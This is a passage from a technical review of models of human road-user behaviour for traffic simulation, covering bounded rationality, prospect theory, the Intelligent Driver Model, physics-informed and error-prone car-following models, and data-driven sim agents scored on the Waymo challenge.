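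*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller version of this game. The turning driver chooses among three accelerations and the oncoming driver among five, with payoffs for safety, efficiency and obeying traffic rules. Earlier models fixed the drivers' degree of rationality or changed it over time by a set formula, but this one uses a neural network to learn it from recorded trajectories. In simulations the model was more realistic than models based on Nash equilibrium. An earlier quantal response model of lane changing, which Lian and colleagues review, predicted decisions with 91.5% accuracy. Such a figure mostly reflects ordinary decisions, so it is weak evidence of how well a model predicts rare failures.

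### Prospect theory and the driver who texts

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, changes how people value outcomes and how they treat probabilities. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates from 1992, the value of a change $x$ is

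$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0\end{cases}$$

and a probability $p$ gets the decision weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.69$ for losses. This function gives small probabilities too much weight.

Suppose speeding up gains a driver 1 unit in saved time, but carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a crash that loses the driver 20,000 units.

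| How the driver judges the crash | Size of the loss | Weight | Loss × weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.20 | Speed up |
| Value function only | 13,700 | 0.00001 | 0.14 | Speed up |
| Value and weighting functions | 13,700 | 0.00035 | 4.9 | Keep the same speed |

The weighting function alone reverses the decision, because it treats a chance of 1 in 100,000 as if it were about 1 in 2,800. (The original gambles had no odds anywhere near this long, so the example stretches the formula well beyond its evidence.)

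Rahmani and colleagues describe drivers as overweighting rare catastrophes in this way. But drivers text at the wheel, even though it sharply raises their odds of a crash. If these drivers gave a rare crash 35 times its proper weight, they would rarely think a message was worth the risk of reading it.

The most likely explanation is that drivers learn about the risk from experience. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000 per occasion, about 90% of drivers would get through 10,000 occasions without one. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes, instead of reading them, tend to choose as if they underweighted rare events. Some drivers may also believe that they personally run no risk, and the weighting function leaves a probability of zero unchanged. Since drivers learn about risk almost entirely from experience, overweighting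 of rare events is a poor default assumption for everyday traffic, though it may suit a driver who has just passed a wreck.

A model can also use the value function without the weighting function. Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2014), in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, did this for car-following. The simulated driver scores each possible acceleration $a$ as

$$U(a) = U_{PT}(a) - w_c\,p_c(a)$$

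where $U_{PT}$ is the prospect-theory value of gaining or losing speed, $p_c$ is the driver's estimate of the chance of a crash within the next few seconds, and $w_c$ is the weight on a crash. The driver then picks an acceleration by a version of softmax. Because the driver judges the speed of the car ahead with an error of about 8%, and no rule forbids collisions, the model can produce them.

The model weighted losses of speed about four times as heavily as gains when fitted to recordings from the I-80 highway in California. The recordings are weak evidence for that figure, because the search for the best parameters began with a loss weight near 4 and the averages for all seven main parameters ended within 12% of their starting values. Individual drivers' loss weights ranged from 0.2 to 9.8.

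### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models limit how many steps drivers take when reasoning about each other. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, such as keeping going. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, and so on:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a\, U(a,\,a_{k-1})$$

Here $a_{k-1}$ is the action the driver expects from someone reasoning one step less. When two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, a level-1 driver expects the other to keep going, so they wait. A level-2 driver expects the other to wait, so they go. If half of all drivers are level-1 and half are level-2, both wait in a quarter of encounters and both go in another quarter. These conflicts come from wrong expectations, which a Nash equilibrium rules out, and not from random slips.

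The predictions depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about level 0. If level-0 drivers always wait, level-1 drivers go and level-2 drivers wait, which reverses the prediction for every driver. The model must also describe what happens next, since drivers usually brake when they see another car setting off.

### Computational rationality

Satisficing, softmax and level-k each specify a shortcut that people are supposed to take. In computational rationality the modeller specifies the limits and goals, and a computer works out the best behaviour available within them:

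$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions based on what the driver has perceived. $\Pi_\theta$ is the set of policies that a driver with limits $\theta$ can carry out, $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, approximates the best policy. Modellers use it to calculate that policy and do not claim that people learn to drive this way.

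Modellers can limit a simulated driver in several ways. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models the seconds after a driver takes back control from automation. It adds noise to the driver's observations, sensitivity to looming to the driver's preferences, and a delay to the driver's actions. Modellers can also limit how far ahead the driver plans, which affects how often simulated drivers collide.

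#### Glancing at a screen

Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2020), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, applied the idea to drivers who divide their attention between the road and a screen. Twelve experienced drivers used a simulator with the speed fixed at 60 or 120 km/h. They had to keep to the middle lane while searching a display for a three-letter target among six or nine items.

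The model has one part that steers, one that searches the screen and a supervisor that decides which of them controls the eyes. While the simulated driver looks at the screen, the steering part has to estimate the car's position from its last known state, and the estimate grows more uncertain. The supervisor learns when the loss from steering without watching the road outweighs the gain from continuing the search, with no glance length specified in advance.

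Although the team did not fit the model to the drivers' data, the model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between conditions in 52 of 60 comparisons. For example, both the model and the drivers took longer glances at the screen when it showed nine items. Five of the eight misses involved lane departures, which were rare and varied greatly between people. The model predicted amounts less accurately. Its glance durations were off by an average of 0.33 s, or 29%, and its search times by 43%, because it was faster than people.

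Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, extended the model to curves, changing speeds and lane-centring assistance, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane. During training, the simulated driver lost sight of the road at random for between 0.2 and 5 s, and so learned how quickly the prospects worsen without vision. The supervisor compares the expected future reward, or value, of the two tasks:

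$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $s$ is the present situation and $s'$ the next one. When the driver looks away, the value of the driving task falls. It falls faster at high speed and more slowly when the assistance is on, so the model predicts shorter glances in the first case and longer ones in the second.

This time the team tuned the model's noise levels and its weight on safe driving using data from the 12 simulator drivers. Without changing these settings, they then compared the model with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars on real roads. Both predictions held, and the model accounted for 97% of the variance in average glance duration across three speed bands, with the assistance on and off.

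That percentage describes six averages, so it shows that the model got the pattern right but provides almost no information about individual glances. The root mean square error was 1.7, against 0.11 for glance durations in the simulator, and the model exaggerated the effect of the assistance. The result is still good evidence for the approach, because the model used settings from a small laboratory experiment to predict how drivers would adapt to a device that the experiment did not include.

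#### Crossing the road with noisy vision

Pedestrians offer a simpler test, because their main decision is when to step out. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) used 280 trials in which 20 people in virtual reality pressed a button when they felt safe to cross in front of a car. The car either kept its speed or slowed to let them cross.

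The simulated pedestrian sees the car's position with a small random error in visual angle, which becomes a larger error in metres when the car is far away. It combines successive observations into a best estimate, then decides whether to cross. One version of the model also includes an aversion to looming, which reduces the reward for crossing when the car's image is growing quickly.

With perfect vision and no aversion to looming, the simulated pedestrian stepped out as soon as it was safe, and its average crossing times were wrong by 2.90 s. Noisy vision alone reduced the error to 1.30 s, looming aversion alone to 0.94 s, and both together to 0.34 s. A single pair of settings for all 20 people did nearly as well, at 0.36 s. The perfect optimiser failed badly, as the third premise predicts. But looming aversion is a preference rather than a limit, and it improved the timing more than noisy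 vision did.

Noisy vision did better at explaining why pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one that is the same number of seconds away. Earlier researchers called this a bias, but in the model it was part of the best policy and appeared only with noisy vision. This is probably because estimates of arrival time vary more for slower cars, which makes caution worthwhile, although Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain it. The effect on whether people accepted a gap fell just short of statistical significance in their own data, but other experiments have found it.

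In a follow-up, *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) modelled a pedestrian and a driver who adapt to each other. They used 34 encounters recorded at a zebra crossing in Leeds. To reflect limits on human movement, modelled pedestrians change speed only between steps and with some effort, and drivers change acceleration gradually. For comparison, the team trained a small neural network to imitate the same encounters.

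| Model | Mismatch with human behaviour (negative log-likelihood) | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating the recordings | 3.92 | 5.92 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m |
| Limits on vision | 3.28 | 4.60 m |
| Limits on movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m |

In the version without limits on movement, pedestrians always darted across first and drivers never had to give way. The version with both kinds of limit produced all three outcomes seen in Leeds, but the pedestrian usually crossed first in its simulations of encounters where the real car had gone first. This version outperformed the imitating network, but 34 encounters are far too few to train a data-driven model properly, so the result is weak evidence about such models in general.

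### Can any behaviour count as rational?

A critic can object that any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits and goals. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for every outcome makes all behaviour optimal. Suppose a driver reads a message for four seconds at 120 km/h. This is the best available policy if the driver badly wants to read the message, believes that the traffic ahead never brakes, or has a poor sense of how much time has passed. All three accounts explain the glance, so a modeller who fits them to driving data can easily mistake a belief for a preference.

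Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta attribute the differences between their model and real drivers in the glance experiments to "the underspecification of these bounds". They may be right, since the model left out things that slow people down, such as pausing to confirm an answer. But if we attribute every wrong prediction to a missing limit, no result can count against the assumption that drivers behave optimally.

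Defenders of the theory reply that researchers can measure the limits separately, hold them fixed and then test the predictions. The 2020 glance model comes closest to this. Its eye-movement and reading times came from earlier research, and only one value, the noise in steering, was adjusted by hand. This left the model open to failure, and it failed in 8 of 60 comparisons.

The Leeds model takes one limit from anatomy. Its pedestrians see less clearly away from the centre of their gaze, at a rate based on measurements of nerve-cell density in the human retina. By that formula, a car 10 degrees from the centre of gaze appears with nearly eight times as much noise as a car at the centre. The overall amount of visual noise, however, came from fitting the model to the 34 encounters. In the 2024 crossing model, both the visual noise and the looming aversion were fitted.

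Cognitive limits can in principle be inferred from behaviour. Zhu and colleagues recovered the memory limits of simulated agents in a maze from fewer than 100 observed steps. But they gave their method a description of how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, and nobody knows the equivalents for a driver in traffic.

So the reply works for some of drivers' limits, but it doesn't settle what their goals are. In the first glance experiment, the researchers told participants to stay in their lane and search quickly, and gave the model matching rewards. Ordinary drivers receive no such instructions. The 2025 model needed a tuned weight on safe driving, and both crossing models used rewards chosen because they led to reasonable behaviour. A stricter test, which none of these experiments included, would measure one person's eyesight, reaction time and willingness to take risks in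 separate tasks, then predict how that person drives.

### Rational, sensible and safe

Behaviour is boundedly rational when it serves a person's own goals as well as that person's limits allow, even if those goals are bad. Suppose a driver values reading a message at 1 unit, counts a crash as a loss of 1,000 units, and puts the probability of a crash at 1 in 10,000. The driver's expected loss from reading is 0.1 units, so reading is the rational choice. If the people in the other car would also lose 20,000 units in the crash, the total expected loss is 2.1 units, and reading is a bad choice for the group as a whole. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala make the same distinction, noting that their theory does not imply that using a screen while driving is safe, or rational in the everyday sense.

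In the 2020 simulator experiment, the busier screen made drivers look away for longer and wander more within the lane. The model did the same because switching attention takes time, so it earned a higher total reward by finishing more of the search in each glance. Similarly, drivers who look away for longer when lane-centring assistance is on are adapting sensibly to the steering help, but they are also less likely to see a car braking ahead.

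The pedestrians' preference for crossing in front of faster cars is a harder case for the argument. The cars in the virtual-reality experiment travelled at about 25 or 50 km/h, and a car has four times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. The model gave every collision the same penalty, whatever the speed. Its policy may be the best one for that reward, but a pedestrian who cared about surviving would want faster collisions to carry a larger penalty.

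A reference driver built on this theory would need a careful driver's goals as well as human limits, and somebody would have to decide what those goals are.

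## The case for physics-informed models, and what physics leaves out

A cognitive model needs an account of a driver's eyes, attention and goals to simulate driving. Traffic engineers have long used simpler equations. The IDM, for example, takes three inputs, all of which a camera above the road can measure. Physics-informed models share the simplicity of such equations, but they also miss the same aspects of driving.

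### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the IDM in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to explain how jams form on German motorways. In its usual form, the acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^{*}}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^{*}=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

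Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the gap is closing. The driver would like to have the gap $s^{*}$. The other symbols are parameters that can differ between drivers:

| Parameter | Meaning | Where it shows | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Desired speed | Empty road | 32 m/s |
| $T$ | Time gap to the car ahead | Dense, steady traffic | 1.5 s |
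| $s_0$ | Gap at a standstill | Queues | 2 m |
| $a$ | Maximum acceleration | Pulling away | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | Approaching slower traffic | 1.5 m/s² |

The example values are those of a simulated line of cars in Treiber, Kesting and Helbing's *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*.

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration. The next term reduces it as the car nears its desired speed. The fourth power delays this reduction, so at half the desired speed the driver still uses 94% of full acceleration. The last term makes the driver brake when the gap is shorter than the desired gap.

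Suppose a driver going 25 m/s is 50 m behind a car going 20 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 + 25 × 5 / (2√1.5) = 90.5 m. The acceleration is 1 − (25/32)⁴ − (90.5/50)² = 1 − 0.37 − 3.28 = −2.65 m/s², which is firm braking. If both cars were going 25 m/s, the desired gap would be 39.5 m and the acceleration almost zero, so the driver would keep the 50 m gap.

Because the parameters have plain meanings, an engineer can see whether a fitted value makes sense. Treiber and colleagues set the maximum acceleration at 0.73 m/s² in 2000, which takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in 45 s. Most cars can do this in less than half the time, but drivers rarely accelerate that hard.

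Fitting is also easy. Counts and speeds from roadside detectors are enough to set several parameters, because desired speed determines the flow on a quiet road and the time gap $T$ determines it on a busy one. The 2000 study reproduced the main features of every kind of jam in its motorway data by varying only $T$. An ordinary workstation of that era could simulate about 100,000 cars in real time.

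The equation matches individual drivers less well. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) compared five equations on 2,100 stretches of driving and judged the IDM suitable, but it accepts an earlier estimate that any car-following model will be wrong by roughly 15–25%.

The time gap $T$ describes how closely a person likes to follow, not how quickly they react. The IDM driver reacts instantly whatever the value of $T$.

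### Why the IDM driver does not crash

A driver approaching a stationary queue at speed $v$ from distance $s$ needs constant braking of at least $b_k = v^2/2s$ to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that, at high approach speeds, the IDM driver brakes at about

$$\frac{b_k^{2}}{b}$$

While the required braking is below the comfortable level $b$, the IDM driver brakes less than required. When it exceeds $b$, the driver brakes harder than required, which brings the situation back under control. At 25 m/s and 100 m from the queue, the required braking is 3.1 m/s² and the driver brakes at 6.5 m/s².

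At 60 m, the formula gives 18 m/s², about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. The IDM therefore avoids some collisions by braking harder than a real car can. A modeller can cap the braking at, say, 8 m/s², but the IDM driver will then hit the queue only if full braking from the moment the queue came into view could not have prevented the collision. People also have collisions they could have avoided, like the driver in the earlier example who had 1.5 s in which to start braking but read a phone for 1.8 s. An IDM driver would have eased off at once.

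*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) points out that arbitrary parameter values can keep simulated cars from colliding without making them drive like people.

### Training a network with an equation

Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, brought physics-informed deep learning to car-following. Their method has four steps:

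1. Fit the IDM, or a similar equation, to recorded driving.
2. Give a neural network the speed, gap and closing speed from the same recordings, and compare its predicted acceleration with the driver's.
3. Pick further combinations of speed, gap and closing speed for which there is no recorded acceleration. Calculate the acceleration from the equation and compare the network's prediction with that.
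4. Adjust the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors.

The weighted sum, or loss, is

$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{i=1}^{N_O}\big(f(x_i)-u_i\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{j=1}^{N_C}\big(f(x_j)-g(x_j)\big)^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's prediction in situation $x$, $u_i$ is the recorded acceleration, and $g(x)$ is the acceleration from the equation. $N_O$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of recorded and added situations. With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary network that ignores the equation, and lower values pull it closer to the equation. After training, the network makes predictions on its own. In a second version of the method, training adjusts the equation's parameters along with the network.

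Mo and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, which they generated from the IDM with added noise. The equation reduced the network's mean squared error by an average of 16.8% in what they call emergency braking, but by only 1.3% in steady cruising. This test strongly favored the equation, since the network received the true IDM parameters. The braking was also mild, capped at 2 m/s². In the simulator experiment by Huang and colleagues, where 18 of 58 drivers crashed, the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s².

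The test on real driving used recordings from the US-101 highway, with training sets of 5 to 100 observations. The fitted equations predicted acceleration worst, the plain network did better, and the network trained with the IDM did best. Its advantage over the plain network was largest with the fewest observations and shrank as the number grew. The advantage remained when the team repeated the comparison 50 times with different random samples, and when it used recordings from the I-80 highway.

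An equation with five parameters improves little after the first few observations. In a separate test, the fitted equation's mean squared error fell only from 0.63 to 0.59 as the training set grew from 5 observations to 100. A network keeps improving with more data, so the best value of $\alpha$ rose towards 1.

These training sets were tiny. The recordings contain ten observations per second, so one car supplies 100 observations in ten seconds. Mo and colleagues had about 45,000 available. The results are good evidence that an equation helps when data are very scarce, but they give little reason to expect it to help much with the large datasets developers now use.

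The team also kept only the 50 stretches of driving closest to the typical one, to make the data more uniform. That is reasonable for testing a training method, but it removes the unusual drivers, who matter most for safety.

The fitted parameters also became somewhat harder to interpret. On artificial data, the joint version recovered all five IDM parameters to within 9% from 400 observations, but with 20 observations its estimate of the standstill gap was off by 69%. On US-101, it estimated a desired speed of 15 to 17 m/s, or about 54 to 60 km/h. That is slower than most people want to drive on an American highway, although Mo and colleagues consider their estimates realistic. The recordings include stop-and-go traffic, so the estimate probably reflects the speed congestion allowed.

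### Later hybrids

Rahmani and colleagues describe a model by Geng and colleagues that combines the IDM with a transformer, a network that can weigh every moment of a car's recent history when making a prediction. They report that the combined model predicts highway trajectories better than either part alone. They also describe a later model by Mo's group that predicts a range of possible accelerations instead of a single value.

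In residual learning, the equation stays in use after training, and the network learns only a correction:

$$\text{predicted acceleration} = g(x) + r(x)$$

If the IDM gives −2.65 m/s² but drivers in that situation usually brake at 1.5 m/s², perhaps because they can see the traffic ahead clearing, the network learns a correction of +1.15 m/s². Modellers usually keep the correction small where they have few recordings, so the prediction there stays close to the IDM's.

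*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model in place of a physics equation. The team gives the model many combinations of speed, gap and closing speed, asks repeatedly what acceleration is appropriate for each, and takes a majority vote of the answers. They then train a small network to reproduce the results. They aim to cover situations that no single driving dataset contains, and report that their method generalises better than physics-based, data-driven and hybrid models on American and German highway recordings.

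The training also rewards stability. If $f_v$, $f_s$ and $f_{\Delta v}$ are the changes in acceleration per unit of speed, gap and closing speed, a small disturbance dies out as it passes down a line of cars when

$$f_v^{2} - 2f_s + 2f_v f_{\Delta v} > 0$$

For the IDM driver who follows at 25 m/s with a 50 m gap, the left side is about 0.03, so the line is stable. But with the parameter values from 2000, IDM traffic is unstable at medium densities, and small disturbances can grow into stop-and-go waves like those on real motorways.

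Stability is a sensible goal for an automated vehicle, one of the uses Wang, Jia and colleagues have in mind, but not for a simulated human, because human drivers do create these waves. Using a language model as the teacher raises a similar problem. Wang, Jia and colleagues value language models partly because their training text includes traffic regulations and driving manuals, but these describe how people ought to drive rather than how they do.

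### What the equation does to rare errors

The word "physics" covers two things in this research. One is the set of limits on how a vehicle can move. A car cannot brake at 18 m/s² or jump sideways into the next lane, whatever state its driver is in. Building these limits into a network removes physically impossible predictions without making the modelled driver more careful. But modellers must make sure that a rule against cars overlapping still allows them to collide.

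A car-following equation is a theory of behaviour. It describes a driver who always watches the car ahead, judges its speed perfectly and responds at once. A network trained to match the equation therefore learns to reproduce the behaviour of an attentive driver.

Suppose one of the recorded drivers was reading a message in the situation from the earlier calculation and did not brake. The data term of the loss pulls the network's prediction towards the recorded acceleration of 0, and the physics term pulls it towards the IDM's −2.65 m/s². If both terms apply to that situation alone, with $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2.65) = −1.6 m/s², so the network is trained to predict moderate braking for a driver who did not brake.

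A plain network trained on squared error also misses inattentive drivers, because it predicts the average response. The IDM equation does more harm in a model that predicts a whole distribution. Such a model could assign a 3% probability to the driver not braking, but a penalty for departing from the IDM would push that probability towards zero.

More data should reduce the problem by letting modellers give the equation less weight. But they usually choose one weight for all situations based on average error, which mostly reflects ordinary driving. Because near-crashes remain scarce even in very large datasets, the equation has the most influence on how the model predicts them, although real drivers follow it least closely in those situations.

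This is an inference from how the training works. Mo and colleagues measured errors in acceleration, speed and position, but not how often their models braked late or crashed. A direct test would vary $\alpha$ and count how many late responses remain.

### Adding human error to car-following

The simplest remedy is to add a reaction delay, so that the modelled driver responds to the traffic as it was a second ago. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) tried this with the IDM. Short delays did not change how well the model fitted ordinary driving, and delays beyond a critical value, somewhat shorter than the time gap, caused collisions. Real drivers take about a second to react and seldom crash, probably because they anticipate what the traffic will do. Records of uneventful driving may therefore be almost useless for estimating a driver's reaction time, even though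 it could decide the outcome of an emergency.

Treiber, Kesting and Helbing's human driver model adds both the errors and the anticipation. Its drivers react late, misjudge the gap by about 5%, and misjudge the closing speed by an amount that grows with distance. Each misjudgement lasts about 20 s. To compensate, the drivers extrapolate the traffic's motion over their reaction time and watch several cars ahead. In the earlier example, a driver who overestimated the gap by 2.5 m and underestimated the closing speed by 0.5 m/s would brake at 2.0 m/s² instead of 2.65 m/s².

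In a simulation without the misjudgements, a line of 100 cars followed a leader that slowed slightly. When drivers watched only the car in front, the line stayed stable with reaction times of up to 0.8 s. When they watched five cars ahead, the limit rose to 1.3 s, and crashes began only above 1.8 s. Treiber and colleagues conclude that anticipation largely cancels out delay and misjudgement, which explains why simple equations describe traffic jams so well. This depends on traffic being predictable. Drivers in this model assume the closing speed will stay constant while they react, so if the car ahead suddenly brakes at 6 m/s², a driver with a one-second delay underestimates the closing speed by 6 m/s.

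Yang, Peng and colleagues went further in 2008 with an "errorable" model, designed to make mistakes so that engineers could test collision-warning systems. They used data from 78 people who had each driven an instrumented car for four weeks. The simulated driver cannot detect small changes in closing speed, reacts after a varying delay, and is sometimes distracted. During a distraction, the model stops updating what the driver perceives and holds the pedals where they are.

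The model crashed 25 times in about eight million simulated miles, which is between two and three times the rate of 120 crashes per 100 million miles that the team derived from American statistics for 2005. The real drivers had covered only 83,000 miles, in which one would expect about 0.1 crashes at the national rate. The model came this close to the national rate from so little driving, which is the best evidence here that a theory of error can make up for missing crash data.

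The distractions are less convincing. Yang and colleagues inferred them from the car's movements, counting a driver as distracted whenever the car's speed was more than one standard deviation from the model's prediction. If ordinary variation follows a normal distribution, about a third of attentive driving would also meet that test. The simulated driver is then distracted at random, regardless of traffic. Drivers in the SHRP 2 study mostly did not look away while a gap was closing, which may be one reason the simulated crash rate was too high. Yang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the simulation leaves out cues that alert real drivers to danger, such as a passenger's warning or the brake lights ahead.

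In Hans van Lint and Simeon Calvert's multi-level framework, a driver's errors depend on how the total demand of the driver's tasks compares with the driver's capacity. If following a car takes 60% of capacity and a conversation takes 30%, the driver copes. If heavy traffic raises the demand of following to 90%, the total is 120%, and the driver perceives less accurately and reacts more slowly. An ordinary car-following equation then turns these errors into movement. The framework explains why the same distraction can be harmless on one road and dangerous on another. However, the SHRP 2 data support the effect of glances better than the effect of mental load, since no crash in the data involved a phone conversation. *Modeling the Imperfect Driver* also extends the human driver model with several types of distraction and reaction times that vary with the situation.

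Recent simulation studies often model slow reactions with a fixed delay. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) adds one to the IDM, and *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) adds a constant delay and estimation errors. A fixed delay makes every driver equally late, so it cannot represent the few who respond much later than the rest. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) represents these differences better by drawing each driver's reaction time from a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.2 s. However, a slow driver in that simulation is always slow, whereas a real driver may be slow only while looking at a phone.

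## The case for data-driven models: scale, coverage and fewer assumptions

Modellers can make the car-following equation more realistic by adding reaction delays, misjudged gaps and spells of distraction, but this covers only the human limits they think to add. Developers of data-driven models start with recordings of people driving instead. Those drivers had ordinary human eyesight, attention and habits, so the data already contain the effects of all their limits, including limits that no psychologist has described. A network that predicts the recordings well enough will reproduce those effects.

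The other half of the argument is that data-driven models can cover more situations. Most cognitive models cover one kind of situation, but a driver crossing a city meets double-parked vans, ambulances, roadworks and cyclists who wave them past. Nobody has written a theory for each of these, but a neural network can be trained without one.

### Learning a limit without naming it

Suppose that in a large set of recordings a car ahead starts to brake, and 3% of the drivers behind do nothing for the next half second. Instead of predicting the average response, the leading traffic simulators assign a probability to every possible next movement, and their developers train them to minimise log loss. If a network gives "no braking" the probability $q$, its average log loss is

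$$-0.03\ln q - 0.97\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q = 0.03$. Training therefore favours the true rate.

Distraction lasts, so failures to brake tend to come in succession. If 3% of drivers fail to brake in a given half second and a model samples each half second independently, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million. But a network's input also includes each car's recent movement, and a car that did not slow when most would have probably has a driver who isn't looking. If 80% of such drivers also fail to brake in the next half second, the network can learn that rate, and so reproduce the effect of inattention, from movement data alone. The chance of two seconds without braking is then 0.03 × 0.8³, or about 1.5%.

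*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes Maia, a set of networks trained on millions of online chess games between amateurs of particular skill levels. Maia predicted the amateurs' moves better than conventional chess engines weakened to play at a similar level, although it had no built-in assumptions about how far ahead people look or what they overlook. But a model can learn errors this way only if they appear often enough in the recordings. Amateurs blunder in almost every game, while drivers very rarely crash, so whether driving recordings contain enough crashes to learn from is a separate empirical question.

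### How a simulated agent works

Most of the best simulated agents use a design borrowed from language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (short chunks) and predict the next one. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes one such agent, SMART-R1, built on an earlier network called SMART.

The developers cut recorded paths into short pieces and group similar pieces into a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens. One token might mean "5 m forward, bending slightly left". They turn the lines on the map into tokens too. The network then relates each road user's tokens to that road user's own past, to the nearby road and to everyone else in the scene. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws one for each road user, adds it to the history and repeats. The probability of a whole future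 is

$$P(S_{1:T}\mid S_0, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi(k_t^i\mid S_{<t}, C)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of all $N$ road users at step $t$, $C$ is the map and other context, and $k_t^i$ is the token drawn for road user $i$. Within a step the draws are independent, so a simulated driver can respond to another's braking only at the next step. Each run produces a different future. In one, the turning car waits for the oncoming car, and in another it goes.

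Pei and colleagues train the network in stages:

1. **Imitation.** The network sees a real history and learns to give a high probability to the token that came next in the recording.
2. **Closed-loop fine-tuning.** The network drives from its own previous outputs. If it drifts 10 cm to the right every half second, it is 80 cm off after four seconds, where few recorded drivers ever were. A technique called CAT-K picks, from the network's most probable tokens at each step, the one closest to the recorded path. The network learns from these choices how to recover.
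3. **Reinforcement fine-tuning.** The network simulates whole scenes, receives a score for their realism and adjusts itself to raise that score. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the previous version.
4. **More closed-loop fine-tuning**, because reinforcement can make the network forget some of what it learned from people.

SMART-R1 has only 7 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. It was trained on about 487,000 scenes, each 9.1 s long.

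Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) also use realism as the reward in *RLFTSim*. A realism score is calculated for a whole set of simulated futures, so they remove one future at a time and give it credit if the score falls without it. They reject displacement error as a reward because an agent in a dangerous situation should respond to the danger rather than swerve back to the recorded path, which would often be unlike human driving.

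### Scoring realism by likelihood

The score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge and measures how probable the real recording is among 32 simulated futures. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive one second of recorded movement and a map, then simulate the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene.

The current version compares ten features. Four concern motion (speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents), three concern other road users (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three concern the road (leaving it, distance to its edge and running a red light). For each road user, the scorer sorts all the simulated values of a feature into bins. If the recorded car was doing 8 m/s and a quarter of its simulated speeds fall in the same bin, that moment has a likelihood of 0.25. In the notation of Ahmadi and colleagues, the total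 is

$$\text{Realism} = \sum_{d} w_d\left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{d,a}\big(k^{*}_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

where $k^{*}_{d,a,t}$ is the bin containing the recorded value of feature $d$ for road user $a$ at time $t$, $\hat P_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values in that bin, $V$ is the set of road users and moments scored, and $w_d$ is the feature's weight.

The leading scores are very close together:

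| Simulated agent | How it learns | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Imitation | 0.7865 |
| SMART-R1 | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.7858 |
| TrajTok | Imitation | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | Imitation with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7846 |
| VBD | Imitation with a diffusion model | 0.7200 |
| CNeVA | Imitation with adjustable behaviour | 0.7145 |

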